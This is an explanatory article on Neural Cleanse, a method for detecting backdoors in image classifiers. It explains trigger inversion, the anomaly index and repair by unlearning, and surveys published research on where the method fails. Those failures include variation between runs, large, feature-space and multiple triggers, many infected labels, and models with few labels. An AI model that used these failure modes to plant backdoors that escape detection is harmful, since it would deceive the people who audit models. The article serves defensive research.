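# Limitations of Neural Cleanse: variation between runs, clean data, and large or feature-space triggers

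## How Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse tests whether an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, contains a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits it as the first approach to reconstructing triggers. After reviewing 183 papers in the field, Abad, Krček and colleagues still included it among the defences they tested in *SoK* (2025). It works well on the attacks its designers had in mind, but its answers can change from one run to the next, and it misses several kinds of trigger that researchers have built since.

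An attacker can plant a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier by pasting a small white square into the corner of some training photographs and changing their labels to "speed limit". The trained network still reads ordinary signs correctly, but it reads stop, yield and no-entry signs as "speed limit" when the square is present. The square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, which the backdoored model gives to inputs carrying the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated such an attack in *BadNets*, using a sticker to make a network read US stop signs as speed limits. They were worried about customers who pay an outside firm to train a network or who download one ready-made.

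Such a customer learns little from ordinary testing. A traffic-sign model infected by Wang and colleagues labelled 96.51% of normal test images correctly, compared with 96.83% for a clean model of the same design, while the trigger worked 97.40% of the time. The method assumes a tester who has the model itself, some computing power and clean data, meaning correctly labelled images without a trigger. The tester has none of the poisoned images and does not know the trigger or the target label. Trigger inversion means using optimisation to search for an input change that acts like a trigger, given only the model and some data.

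What makes the search worthwhile is a guess about size. If nobody has tampered with the label "yield", forcing the network to read every picture as "yield" should mean repainting a good part of each picture. Forcing it to read every picture as "speed limit" takes one small square, because the attacker has trained in a shortcut. Write δ for the smallest change that sends all images to a given label, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues' claim is then

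δ(target label) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any other label)

Neural Cleanse expects the smallest change that sends images to the attacker's target label to be no larger than the attacker's trigger, and the trigger to be much smaller than the change needed to reach any other label. The first part is true almost by definition, because the trigger is itself a change that sends images to the target label, though real triggers fail on a few images. The second part is an assumption that holds if the attacker chose a small trigger and the other labels are hard to reach.

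### Searching for a trigger

Since the tester does not know the target label, the method treats each label in turn as a candidate and looks for the smallest patch that sends all images to it. Two arrays of numbers describe the patch. The mask, m, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the patch overwrites it, and the pattern, Δ, gives the colour that does the overwriting. An image x with the patch applied becomes

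x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

pixel by pixel, with one mask value shared by all the colour channels of a pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. In between the two mix: a pixel of brightness 100, under a mask value of 0.25 and a pattern value of 200, comes out at 125. Earlier attacks used only the values 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues allowed the whole range because gradient-based optimisation needs quantities that it can change by small amounts.

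The size of a patch is its mask norm, the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm). An opaque square of four by four pixels has a mask norm of 16, and so does a film of strength 0.1 spread over 160 pixels, because the norm measures the total amount of overwriting, not the area covered.

For a candidate label y, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the patched image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is close to zero when the network is confident that the patched image belongs to y and grows as that confidence falls. The other term is the mask norm |m|, multiplied by a weight λ. Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, adjusts the mask and pattern together, batch after batch, while the network's own weights stay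 fixed.

If λ is too small, the search puts too little weight on shrinking the patch; if it is too large, the search shrinks the patch until it no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the run, aiming to keep more than 99% of the images flipping to the candidate label. Their published code (Wang 2018, *visualizer.py*) starts with λ at zero, so that the optimiser first finds any patch that works, however big. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, λ takes a positive starting value. From then on, ten successful steps in a row raise it by a factor of 1.5, and ten failures in a row cut it by a factor of about 1.8. The success rate ends up hovering around 99%, as the mask shrinks until the patch begins to fail and then grows back.

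The code keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%. It stops early once λ has moved in both directions and the best mask norm has improved by 1% or less for twenty steps. Both arrays pass through the tanh function, which maps any number into a fixed range, so the optimiser cannot push a mask value above 1 or a colour outside the legal scale. If no mask ever reaches 99%, the code returns the last one it had, and a tester who looks only at the masks will not see that the search failed.

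The result of this search is called the recovered trigger, as distinct from the attacker's original trigger. Every label yields one, even in a clean model, because a large enough patch can make the model assign almost any picture to any label. The success rate of a recovered trigger doesn't show whether a label was attacked, since the rule for λ forces it to about 99% for all labels. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which ran Neural Cleanse as a comparison on classifiers built from the image-and-text model CLIP, the recovered triggers for attacked labels succeeded more than 99% of the time, within 0.61 percentage points of those for the other labels. Neural Cleanse can therefore tell the labels apart only by their mask norms.

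### Comparing the labels

A classifier with 43 labels gives 43 mask norms, and the remaining task is to decide whether one of them is abnormally small. The mean and standard deviation are poor tools for this, because the outlier itself drags the mean towards it and inflates the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues use the median, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the distance of every norm from the median, then take the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median in these scaled units:

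anomaly index = |mask norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

A label with an index above 2 counts as infected, provided that its norm lies below the median. Unusually large norms do not matter.

For example, one infected traffic-sign model, trained on the German benchmark GTSRB with its 43 labels, had a median mask norm of 64.47 and a scaled deviation of 13.24. The smallest norm, 16.12 for label 33, was 48.35 below the median, which gives an anomaly index of 48.35 / 13.24 = 3.65. No other label fell below the cut-off of about 38 (64.47 − 2 × 13.24). The recovered norm is also very close to 16, the norm of an opaque four-by-four square, and Wang and colleagues used a white square of that size as the trigger on this dataset.

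Neural Cleanse interprets an anomaly index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. That figure assumes normally distributed norms, but, as the paper acknowledges, mask norms cannot be negative and need not be symmetric. The threshold of 2 is better treated as a convention that the paper tested on a handful of models.

Running a separate search for every label takes time. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. For the largest models, a full analysis could take up to 17 days. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of the labels settled after about ten iterations. A faster version therefore stops all the searches early and completes them only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 randomly chosen labels, which are used to estimate the normal spread. This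 cut the time for the face model to 1.3 hours, and the anomaly index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91).

### The results in 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They made four of them with the BadNets recipe, on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and two sets of faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). They stamped a white square in the bottom right corner of 10 to 20% of the training images and gave those images the target label. The square covered 1 to 2% of the image. The other two models came from the researchers who invented the Trojan Attack, which needs no access to the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger to activate particular neurons in a trained network, then retrains the network to tie those neurons to the target label. Both Trojan models recognise 2,622 faces. One has a square as its trigger and the other has a watermark of text with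 a symbol, each covering 7% of the image.

All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The infected label had the smallest mask norm in each infected model. The verdicts were the same when held-out test images replaced the training images.

This clean separation comes from only six infected models, four of which have the same white square in the same corner. The method was also less accurate at flagging individual labels than at judging whole models. In the infected YouTube Face model it flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one, and in the Trojan model with the square trigger it flagged one uninfected label. The threshold alone may not explain the 23 false alarms. A normal distribution would put about 2.3% of labels, or 29 of the 1,283, more than two deviations below the median, but the clean YouTube Face model, with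 equally many labels, had no false alarms. Wang and colleagues were not concerned about the false alarms. They argued that a label with a small recovered trigger is easier to attack whether or not anyone planted a backdoor there, and that repairing it does little harm.

Neural Cleanse recommends repairing the model by unlearning. The tester takes a sample of clean training images (10% of the original set in most of the experiments), pastes the recovered trigger onto a fifth of them, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model for one more pass through this sample. Because a stop sign with the patch on it is still labeled "stop", the network learns to ignore the patch. The experiments measured the effect with the attacker's original trigger and included a control in which each model was retrained on clean images alone.

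| Infected model | Labels | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean images only | Accuracy before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| PubFig | 65 | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% → 97.38% |
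| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% → 79.20% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% → 78.80% |

In the control for the four BadNets models, extra training on clean images alone left the backdoor almost intact. Adding the recovered trigger to the training removed most of it, so the recovered trigger must have had a lot in common with the original. The same inference can't be made for the two Trojan models, because training on clean images accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's removal. The recovered triggers in those models also looked quite different from the originals and were in a different part of the picture. The Trojan models became more accurate because the attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2% and retraining restored it.

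### What the method takes for granted

The formula for x′ has a single mask and a single pattern, and the search applies both unchanged to every image. This suits a patch trigger, a fixed pattern pasted onto a limited area of the image, though even a plain white square escaped detection in the 2019 tests once it was large enough. Abad and colleagues call triggers that stay the same for every input static, and those that vary with the input dynamic. A blended trigger is also static, but it is mixed faintly into the whole image, so its mask norm need not be small. A feature-space trigger is a transformation, such as a warp, a colour filter or a change of style. Its pixel changes depend on the image, so no fixed pair of m and Δ can reproduce it exactly. Semantic triggers are natural objects or properties of the scene used as triggers. NIST cites researchers who poisoned face-recognition systems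 with sunglasses and earrings, and warns that semantic triggers and triggers that change with the input would challenge reconstruction methods, which generally assume a fixed pattern.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If an attacker trains a backdoor that fires only on stop signs, the smallest patch that moves all images to "speed limit" may be no smaller than usual. Wang and colleagues proposed searching separately for each pair of source and target labels, which for 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This worked on the one infected pair of digits they tried, and they left a scheme that needs less computation for later. Several triggers can also share a target label. When nine white squares in nine positions all led to the same traffic-sign label, one run found and patched only one of them, and it took three rounds of detection and repair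 to bring every square's success rate below 5%. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions have significant difficulty with composite triggers, which are made of several parts.

The comparison needs most labels to be uninfected, because it treats the median norm as normal. Each additional infected label adds a small norm, which lowers the median and widens the spread, until no single label stands out. On the traffic-sign model, this happened once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for the digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. The searches still succeeded in the traffic-sign experiment, where every infected label had a smaller mask than every uninfected one. Only the comparison failed, and a person looking through the recovered triggers could still have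 spotted the squares.

The clean images have to resemble those the model will process in use. The search only looks for a patch that flips the classification of the tester's images, and a patch found with a small or unusual collection may fail on other pictures. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the full training set, which a customer who downloads a model will rarely have. Abad and colleagues describe a clean held-out dataset as a standard assumption in the literature, but they call access to clean training data unrealistic for models that circulate on public repositories, and suggest that defences should use other images from the same distribution.

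Finally, the method depends on the search finding small enough masks. The inequality behind it concerns the smallest possible change for each label, but the anomaly index compares the masks that the optimiser returned, and gradient descent does not guarantee that these are the smallest. If the search returns a large mask for the target label, that label does not stand out from the others and the method misses the backdoor. The method can also raise a false alarm if the search happens to find an unusually small mask for a clean label.

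## Why repeated runs recover different triggers

Two runs of Neural Cleanse on the same model and label can return triggers that differ in shape, colour or position. Sometimes this happens because the search stops, at random, at one of many patches that are larger than necessary. A backdoored model also responds to many triggers besides the attacker's, so even a perfect search could return different patches across runs.

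The mask norms help to distinguish a failed run from runs that found different triggers of similar size. If two recovered triggers both work on 99% of the images, but one has a norm of 15 and the other a norm of 40, the run that returned 40 has failed, because a smaller patch exists. If both have a norm of 15 and look nothing alike, both runs may have worked, and more computing time will not make them agree.

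### How chance enters the search

The objective of Neural Cleanse is not convex, meaning it is not shaped like a single bowl. The network's output rises and falls irregularly as the patch changes, and the formula for the patched image multiplies the mask by the pattern, which would make the problem non-convex even for a very simple classifier. Gradient descent can therefore settle in a local optimum, a patch that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. With a convex objective, it would reach the same lowest value in every run.

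The multiplication matters because it ties each pixel's colour to its mask value. For a single image the gradients are

∂ℓ/∂Δ = m · ∂ℓ/∂x′

∂ℓ/∂m = (Δ − x) · ∂ℓ/∂x′

with the mask gradient summed over the colour channels. Where the mask is close to 0, a change of colour hardly affects the loss, so the search gets little information about which colour would help there. The mask, for its part, grows only at pixels whose present colour helps. A pixel that starts out with a bad colour can fade from the patch before the search has found a better one for it. (Adam, the optimiser, scales up small gradients and so offsets part of this effect.)

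Neural Cleanse starts each label from a random mask and pattern, so different pixels drop out in different runs. The order of the image batches adds more randomness, because each update uses only a few of the images. The changing weight on the size penalty, λ, can then magnify small differences. By the time λ rises above zero, the search has already found a patch that works. It then mostly trims that patch, because moving to another part of the image would usually mean passing through patches that are larger or work less well.

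*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that local optima can keep Neural Cleanse from detecting even the patch triggers it was designed for. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the search had no shortcut to find for the uninfected label "airplane" and produced a trigger that resembled an airplane.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for labels that did have a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues ran the published Neural Cleanse code on backdoored networks of 19 to 152 layers. The trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, and it worked more than 99% of the time in every network. In the deeper networks, the recovered triggers looked less like the white patch and more like the target class. They suggest that deeper networks extract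 more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, but this is a guess.

An opaque patch covering 3.5% of a 32-by-32 image has a mask norm of about 36. If a search on a model backdoored with such a patch returns a larger norm, it has missed a better solution, since the attacker's own patch has a smaller norm. Only someone who knows the original trigger can make this check.

### The set of valid triggers

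A better search cannot remove all the variation between runs, because the attacker trains the network to respond to the trigger but does not train it to ignore similar patterns.

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) investigated why recovered triggers varied so much between runs, especially when the original trigger had a complex pattern. They planted a 3×3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and repeated the search with different random seeds. The recovered triggers filled a continuous region in the space of possible patches, and many had a higher attack success rate than the original. Qiao and colleagues concluded that a backdoored model generalises from the one trigger in its training data. They call the resulting set of working triggers the valid trigger distribution.

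This set can also consist of separate parts. One of the triggers Qiao and colleagues tested was a checkerboard. The model responded to it and to its inverse, with black and white swapped, as well as to some patterns in between. The inverse is as different from the original as a black-and-white patch can be, since all nine pixels differ. Qiao and colleagues don't explain this result, but one likely reason is that they trained the backdoor with the trigger at random positions. Shifting a checkerboard sideways by one pixel gives its inverse except at the edge, so the inverted patch contains six of the nine original pixels in their original arrangement, one pixel over. A network that responds to the trigger anywhere in the image could easily treat the two patches as the same.

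Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the effect of the starting point using their own search method, not Neural Cleanse. They backdoored ten traffic-sign models, each with a different randomly coloured two-by-two-pixel trigger, and searched each model from 50 different starting patches. All the recovered patches were about equally effective, but only some resembled the original trigger. The 50 recovered patches for each model usually fell into four to six clusters. Because all the patches worked, the starting point only determined which valid trigger the search found, and a longer search would probably not have made the runs converge on the same one.

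The patch nearest to the original differed from it by 0.17 on average (root mean squared error, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1). Harikumar and colleagues call the nearest patches almost identical to the originals. For comparison, two patches of independent random colours would typically differ by about 0.41, and the nearest of 50 random patches would differ from the original by rather less. The researchers found the nearest patch by comparing all 50 with the original, which an investigator cannot do.

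They attribute the clusters to how the network fits its training data, which give the target label to two very different kinds of picture: real examples of the class, and pictures of other things with the patch added. To fit both, the network interpolates between them, so it gives the target label to a range of inputs that includes several separate groups of triggers.

The effect also occurs with larger images. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter used ImageNet photographs and found effective triggers that looked quite unlike the originals. In one model with five classes, two of these triggers succeeded 89.2% and 85.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own trigger. Patches made in the same way caused few errors in clean classifiers, which suggests that the weakness came from the backdoor training.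 *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) listed multiple valid triggers among the known side effects of poisoning.

The newest paper, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), goes further and argues that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. It also finds that these alternatives often still work after a repair has disabled the original trigger. But they are tailored to each image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that works on all images. Tailored changes can fool clean networks too, so these results are weaker evidence about the patches Neural Cleanse might return. The paper leaves alternatives that work on all images to future work.

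The size penalty in Neural Cleanse narrows the choice among valid triggers, but it does not distinguish between triggers with the same mask norm. The norm ignores colour, so a three-by-three checkerboard and its inverse both have a norm of 9. It also ignores position, so a three-by-three trigger that works anywhere in a 32-by-32 image has the same norm in all 30 × 30 = 900 possible places.

Wang and colleagues created such a tie on purpose by giving one traffic-sign label nine white-square triggers, and a single run found only one. The squares sat in the four corners, at the four edges and in the centre, and each worked more than 90% of the time. Adding a second square to the mask would have raised the norm by 16 and barely raised the success rate, so the search favoured a single square. Yet three rounds of search and unlearning disabled all nine. If each round recovered one square, the search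 never found the other six, so unlearning one square must have weakened others. The squares' shared shape and colour probably helped. Nine unrelated patterns might have taken more rounds to disable.

### Repairing a model with one recovered trigger

If unlearning any one valid trigger removed the backdoor, it would matter little which one the search returned. Qiao and colleagues tested whether it does. They started from ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A three-by-three patch of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions are counted as the same pattern. The researchers trained a backdoored model for each of the 51, pasting the trigger at a random position onto 1% of the training images. The triggers had success rates between 92.3% and 99.8%.

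Qiao and colleagues used a simplified version of Neural Cleanse as their baseline. They gave the search the target label and the size of the trigger. It started from random colours and adjusted the trigger's nine pixels by gradient descent, in five passes over 8,000 clean images. They ran it ten times on each model, or 510 times in all. They then used each recovered trigger separately to repair the model, retraining it for ten passes with the trigger on 1% of the images and all the labels correct. They used another 2,000 images to measure how often the attacker's original trigger still worked.

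After these repairs, the original trigger's success rate ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. For some of the 51 patterns, almost any recovered trigger led to a good repair. For the harder ones, the outcome for the same model depended heavily on the random seed. Repair with the original trigger, which a real investigator does not have, left an average success rate of 2.4%, so the retraining procedure did not cause the failures. The recovered triggers often had little in common with the originals, as Qiao and colleagues point out, so the retrained model had learned to ignore a patch that the attacker would not use.

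### Recovering the whole set with MESA

Qiao and colleagues therefore proposed to recover the whole set of valid triggers and unlearn all of them. A generative model, a network that turns random numbers into new examples of something, suits this task, but such models normally learn from existing examples. Here there are none, because the only way to find out whether a patch is valid is to try it on the backdoored model. There are too many patches to try them all, since nine colour pixels with 256 levels per channel allow about 10^65. Qiao and colleagues' method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), learns only from the results of testing patches on the backdoored model.

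MESA applies several thresholds β, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, to the success rate F(x) of a patch x. The patches with F(x) > β form a set, and a higher threshold gives a smaller set inside it. A separate generator for each threshold learns to produce patches spread as evenly as possible over its set. Combined, the generators approximate the full distribution in steps. The most effective patches belong to every set, so they appear most often.

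To train a generator G, MESA feeds it a batch of random numbers z, pastes the resulting patches onto clean images and runs these through the backdoored model. It then adjusts the generator to minimise

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · I

The max term penalises patches that fall short of the threshold. Above the threshold it is zero, so making patches more effective does not reduce the penalty further. In practice F is the probability the model assigns to the target label, because the success rate changes in jumps and provides no gradient.

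The quantity I rewards variety by measuring how much information the patches carry about the random numbers z that produced them. A second small network estimates I. If the generator always returned the same patch, I would be zero, because the patch would carry no information about z. The method's name includes "max-entropy" because raising I raises the entropy of the patches, which measures how widely they spread. The weight α balances variety against effectiveness. With α at 0, the generator concentrated on a small number of patches, and with α at 10, it spread them so widely that the average success rate was low. Qiao and colleagues chose an α of 0.1.

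To defend a model, MESA first runs on every label. With β = 0.8, the average success rate of the generated patches was above 94.3% for the true target label in all 51 models, and below 5.8% for every other label. Unlike in Neural Cleanse, success rates can separate the target label from the others, because MESA fixes the patch size at nine pixels, which is too small to make a model predict an uninfected label. The generators for the target label then produce a variety of triggers for unlearning.

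After repair by MESA with β = 0.9, the original triggers succeeded 3.4% of the time on average and 5.9% in the worst case. With the other thresholds, the success rate stayed below 9.1% for all 51 triggers. Results were similar for triggers with random colours on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### How far this applies to Neural Cleanse

The 51 triggers are good evidence that one recovered trigger may not be enough for a repair. They are only indirect evidence about Neural Cleanse, because the baseline has no mask and always returns a full three-by-three patch. Neural Cleanse also searches over the trigger's size and shape, which could make its results vary more, but its size penalty could reduce the variation by favoring some triggers over others that work equally well. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

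The baseline was also given the target label. The range from 2.4% to 51.4% therefore measures repair quality, not how often Neural Cleanse would detect these backdoors. Detection depends on the norms of the recovered masks, and two triggers that look very different can have the same norm.

The comparison with MESA is also somewhat uneven, because MESA repaired each model with a variety of triggers and the baseline used only one. A natural test would have been to pool the ten baseline triggers for a model and unlearn them together. This might have closed much of the gap, at least where the ten searches had found triggers in different parts of the set. MESA also requires the trigger's size as an input, and it works less well on larger patches. When Sun and colleagues used it to generate 30 by 30 pixel patches for a two-class ImageNet model, the patches succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared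 with 91.6% for the original trigger.

Wang and colleagues had more success with complex triggers. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in four models, unlearning still brought the attack's success rate below 4.2%. Several differences might explain this. Wang and colleagues put their triggers in a fixed corner, while Qiao and colleagues placed theirs at random. Wang and colleagues also poisoned at least 10% of the training images in their standard attack and put the recovered trigger on 20% of the images in their standard repair, while Qiao and colleagues used 1% for both. Nobody seems to have varied these differences one at a time.

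No published study appears to have run the original Neural Cleanse many times on one model and reported how much the recovered triggers vary between seeds. Wang and colleagues averaged some of their results over ten rounds but did not report the spread.

### Original and recovered triggers in the 2019 tests

The 2019 paper shows how far a single recovered trigger can be from the original. Wang and colleagues compared the two triggers in all six of their infected models, both visually and by which neurons they activate.

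| Infected model | Norm of original trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Same place in the image? | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | Yes | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | Yes | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | Yes | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | Yes | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | No | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | No | 0.117 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger is roughly the white square in the correct corner, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this. The model may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, so that a slightly different patch works better. The size penalty also removes pixels the backdoor does not need, which cut the norm by 70% in the PubFig model.

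The success threshold may also contribute. In four of the six models, the original trigger worked on only 97% to 98% of the test images, while the search target is 99%. The attacker's own trigger would miss that target, so the search has to return a slightly different one.

The recovered trigger for Trojan Square, one of the two Trojan models, has less than a tenth of the original's norm. To see whether it still activates the same backdoor, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. The ratio was 0.104, so the two triggers share about a fifth of their most important neurons. For the traffic-sign model, the ratio was 0.892, and the triggers share about 94%. Two groups picked at random would have a ratio of about 0.005, so the recovered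 trigger for Trojan Square uses part of the original mechanism, but it reaches the target label mostly through other neurons.

Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between recovered and original triggers to the retraining in the Trojan Attack, which disturbs other neurons besides the selected ones, so that a wider range of triggers can set off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest trigger it can find. If their explanation is right, this trigger differs from the original because many triggers work, not because the search failed. In all six models, the recovered trigger has a smaller norm than the original, which is consistent with this explanation.

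How closely two triggers match depends on the measure. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for evaluating backdoor attacks and defences, uses the overlap of the two masks, which is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. This score depends on position and shape, but not on colour or whether the recovered trigger works. A trigger recovered in the wrong corner scores 0 even if it works perfectly. If the original trigger is a checkerboard, a recovered copy with inverted colours still scores 1 when it is in the right place.

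### What an investigator can infer

A recovered trigger shows that a particular patch makes the model assign one label to the tester's images. The tester can confirm this on new images, and it is true regardless of what the attacker's trigger looked like.

The appearance of the patch is a much less reliable guide to the original. A compact patch that recurs in the same corner across runs is a reasonable lead, and it would have been correct for the four BadNets models. With Trojan Square, however, an investigator following that lead would have searched the wrong part of the image for something far too small. The investigator cannot distinguish these cases from the recovered trigger alone. Agreement between runs is only limited evidence, because several searches with the same size penalty can all find the same compact substitute. Recovering one trigger also does not rule out others for the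 same label, as the nine squares show.

How much this matters depends on how the investigator plans to use the recovered trigger. One of Wang and colleagues' defences is a filter that rejects an input if it strongly activates the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the images carrying the original trigger in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

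The greatest risk comes when judging whether a repair has worked, because the investigator can test it only with the recovered trigger. Wang and colleagues tried to repair Trojan Square by pruning, or switching off, the neurons that the recovered trigger activates most. After they pruned 30% of the neurons in the layer, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, so the repair looked largely successful, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Running the search again after a repair, from several new starting points, gives the investigator some chance of noticing such a failure, because any small patch that still works is a sign that the backdoor has survived.

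## How differences in trigger size change the verdict

Differences between recovered triggers affect the verdict only when they change the mask norms. A poor search for the target label's trigger can hide a backdoor, and so can uneven searches for the other labels' triggers, because Neural Cleanse compares the target label's norm with theirs.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor for one label of a ten-label classifier. Neural Cleanse returns these invented norms, with the infected label first:

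20, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 66, 70, 75

The median is 59. The ten distances from it are 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, 11, 11, 16 and 39, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 7 and the scaled deviation is 1.4826 × 7 = 10.38. The infected label lies 39 below the median, so its anomaly index is 39 / 10.38 = 3.76, well above the threshold of 2.

Suppose that in a second run the search for the infected label gets stuck at a norm of 40. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the label's distance from the median shrinks to 19 and its index falls to 1.83. The model then passes as clean, even though the infected label still has the smallest norm of the ten.

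In a third run the search for the infected label works perfectly and returns 20 again, but the other norms spread out to 35, 45, 52, 58, 60, 68, 75, 85 and 95. The median is still 59 and the MAD has risen to 15, so the index is only 39 / 22.24 = 1.75. No norm can be below zero, so the index of a small mask can't exceed the median divided by the scaled deviation. Once the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, even a norm of zero would score less than 2, which makes detection impossible.

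False alarms arise in the same way. If a clean label replaces the infected one in the first list and the search returns a norm of 45 for it, its index is 1.35. If another run finds a smaller patch, with a norm of 37, the index rises to 2.12 and the test wrongly calls the label infected, even though that run was better at minimizing the norm.

Very similar norms can also cause false alarms. In a clean model with norms of 48, 57, 58, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62 and 63, the first label has an index of 5.17, even though its patch is only a fifth smaller than the median. In the first list, a label with the same norm of 48 scored 1.06.

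### Models with few labels

With two labels the test cannot work at all, as Qiu and colleagues proved. Call the smaller norm t₁ and the larger t₂. The median is their average, and both norms lie the same distance from it, (t₂ − t₁)/2. This distance is therefore also the MAD, and it cancels:

anomaly index = [(t₂ − t₁)/2] / [1.4826 × (t₂ − t₁)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

In a two-label model, norms of 5 and 500 give the same index as norms of 50 and 51, about 0.67. Every two-label model therefore passes, whether or not it has a backdoor. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any value below 0.67 would flag every two-label model.

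A third label makes the index vary, but in an unhelpful way. Call the norms a < b < c. The median is b, and the three distances from it are 0, b − a and c − b, so the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps. If the lower gap is the smaller one, the index is 0.67 again. Otherwise it is

(b − a) / [1.4826 × (c − b)]

and exceeds 2 only if the lower gap is about three times the upper one. Suppose the infected label has a norm of 15 and one clean label has 60. If the other clean label has 80, the index is 1.52 and the test misses the backdoor. If it has 70, the index is 3.04. The verdict depends on how close together the two clean norms happen to be. A clean model with norms of 50, 60 and 62 scores 3.37. If clean norms were independent draws from a normal distribution, the test would flag about 23% of clean three-label models.

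With five labels, a change in one or two clean norms can still reverse the verdict. Norms of 15, 50, 60, 70 and 80 give an index of 3.04, and norms of 15, 40, 60, 75 and 90 give 1.52. Models with so few labels are common in testing. TrojAI, a US government programme that publishes models for testing backdoor detectors, used five-label classifiers in its first round and classifiers with 5 to 25 labels in the next two, according to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020).

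One solution is to judge each label by itself, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) proposed in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. For each clean image, their method searches for a small change that moves it to the other label, then applies that change to other images of the same class and records the share that also switch. In a clean model, a change made for one image seldom works on another. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. The method reports a backdoor if the average share is above one half.

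The cut-off of one half comes from an identity. Take two random images of the same class and find a change for each. Let P₂ be the probability that each change also works on the other image, and P₀ the probability that neither does. The average share is then

1/2 + (P₂ − P₀)/2

It exceeds one half when changes work in both directions more often than in neither, regardless of image size or the number of labels.

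Xiang and colleagues tested this rule on two-label models, using 20 clean images per class. With a mask-and-pattern search taken from Neural Cleanse, the method identified the backdoors in 103 of 105 infected models and raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean ones. The mask norms alone also separated target labels from the rest, but only among models for the same dataset. Images of 96 by 96 pixels produced larger norms than images of 32 by 32, so no single cut-off worked for both. A tester therefore needs clean reference models for the same task to judge a two-label model by its norms.

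### What a threshold of 2 means

A model with many labels has a different problem, because each label is another chance for a false alarm. If clean norms were independent and normally distributed, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two scaled deviations below the median. The chance that none of 43 labels does so is 0.977⁴³, or 0.37, so the test would flag about 63% of clean traffic-sign models. It would flag 21% of clean models with ten labels and practically 100% with the 1,283 labels of the YouTube Face model. The "more than 95%" in the 2019 paper can at best apply to a single label chosen in advance, not to the most extreme of many.

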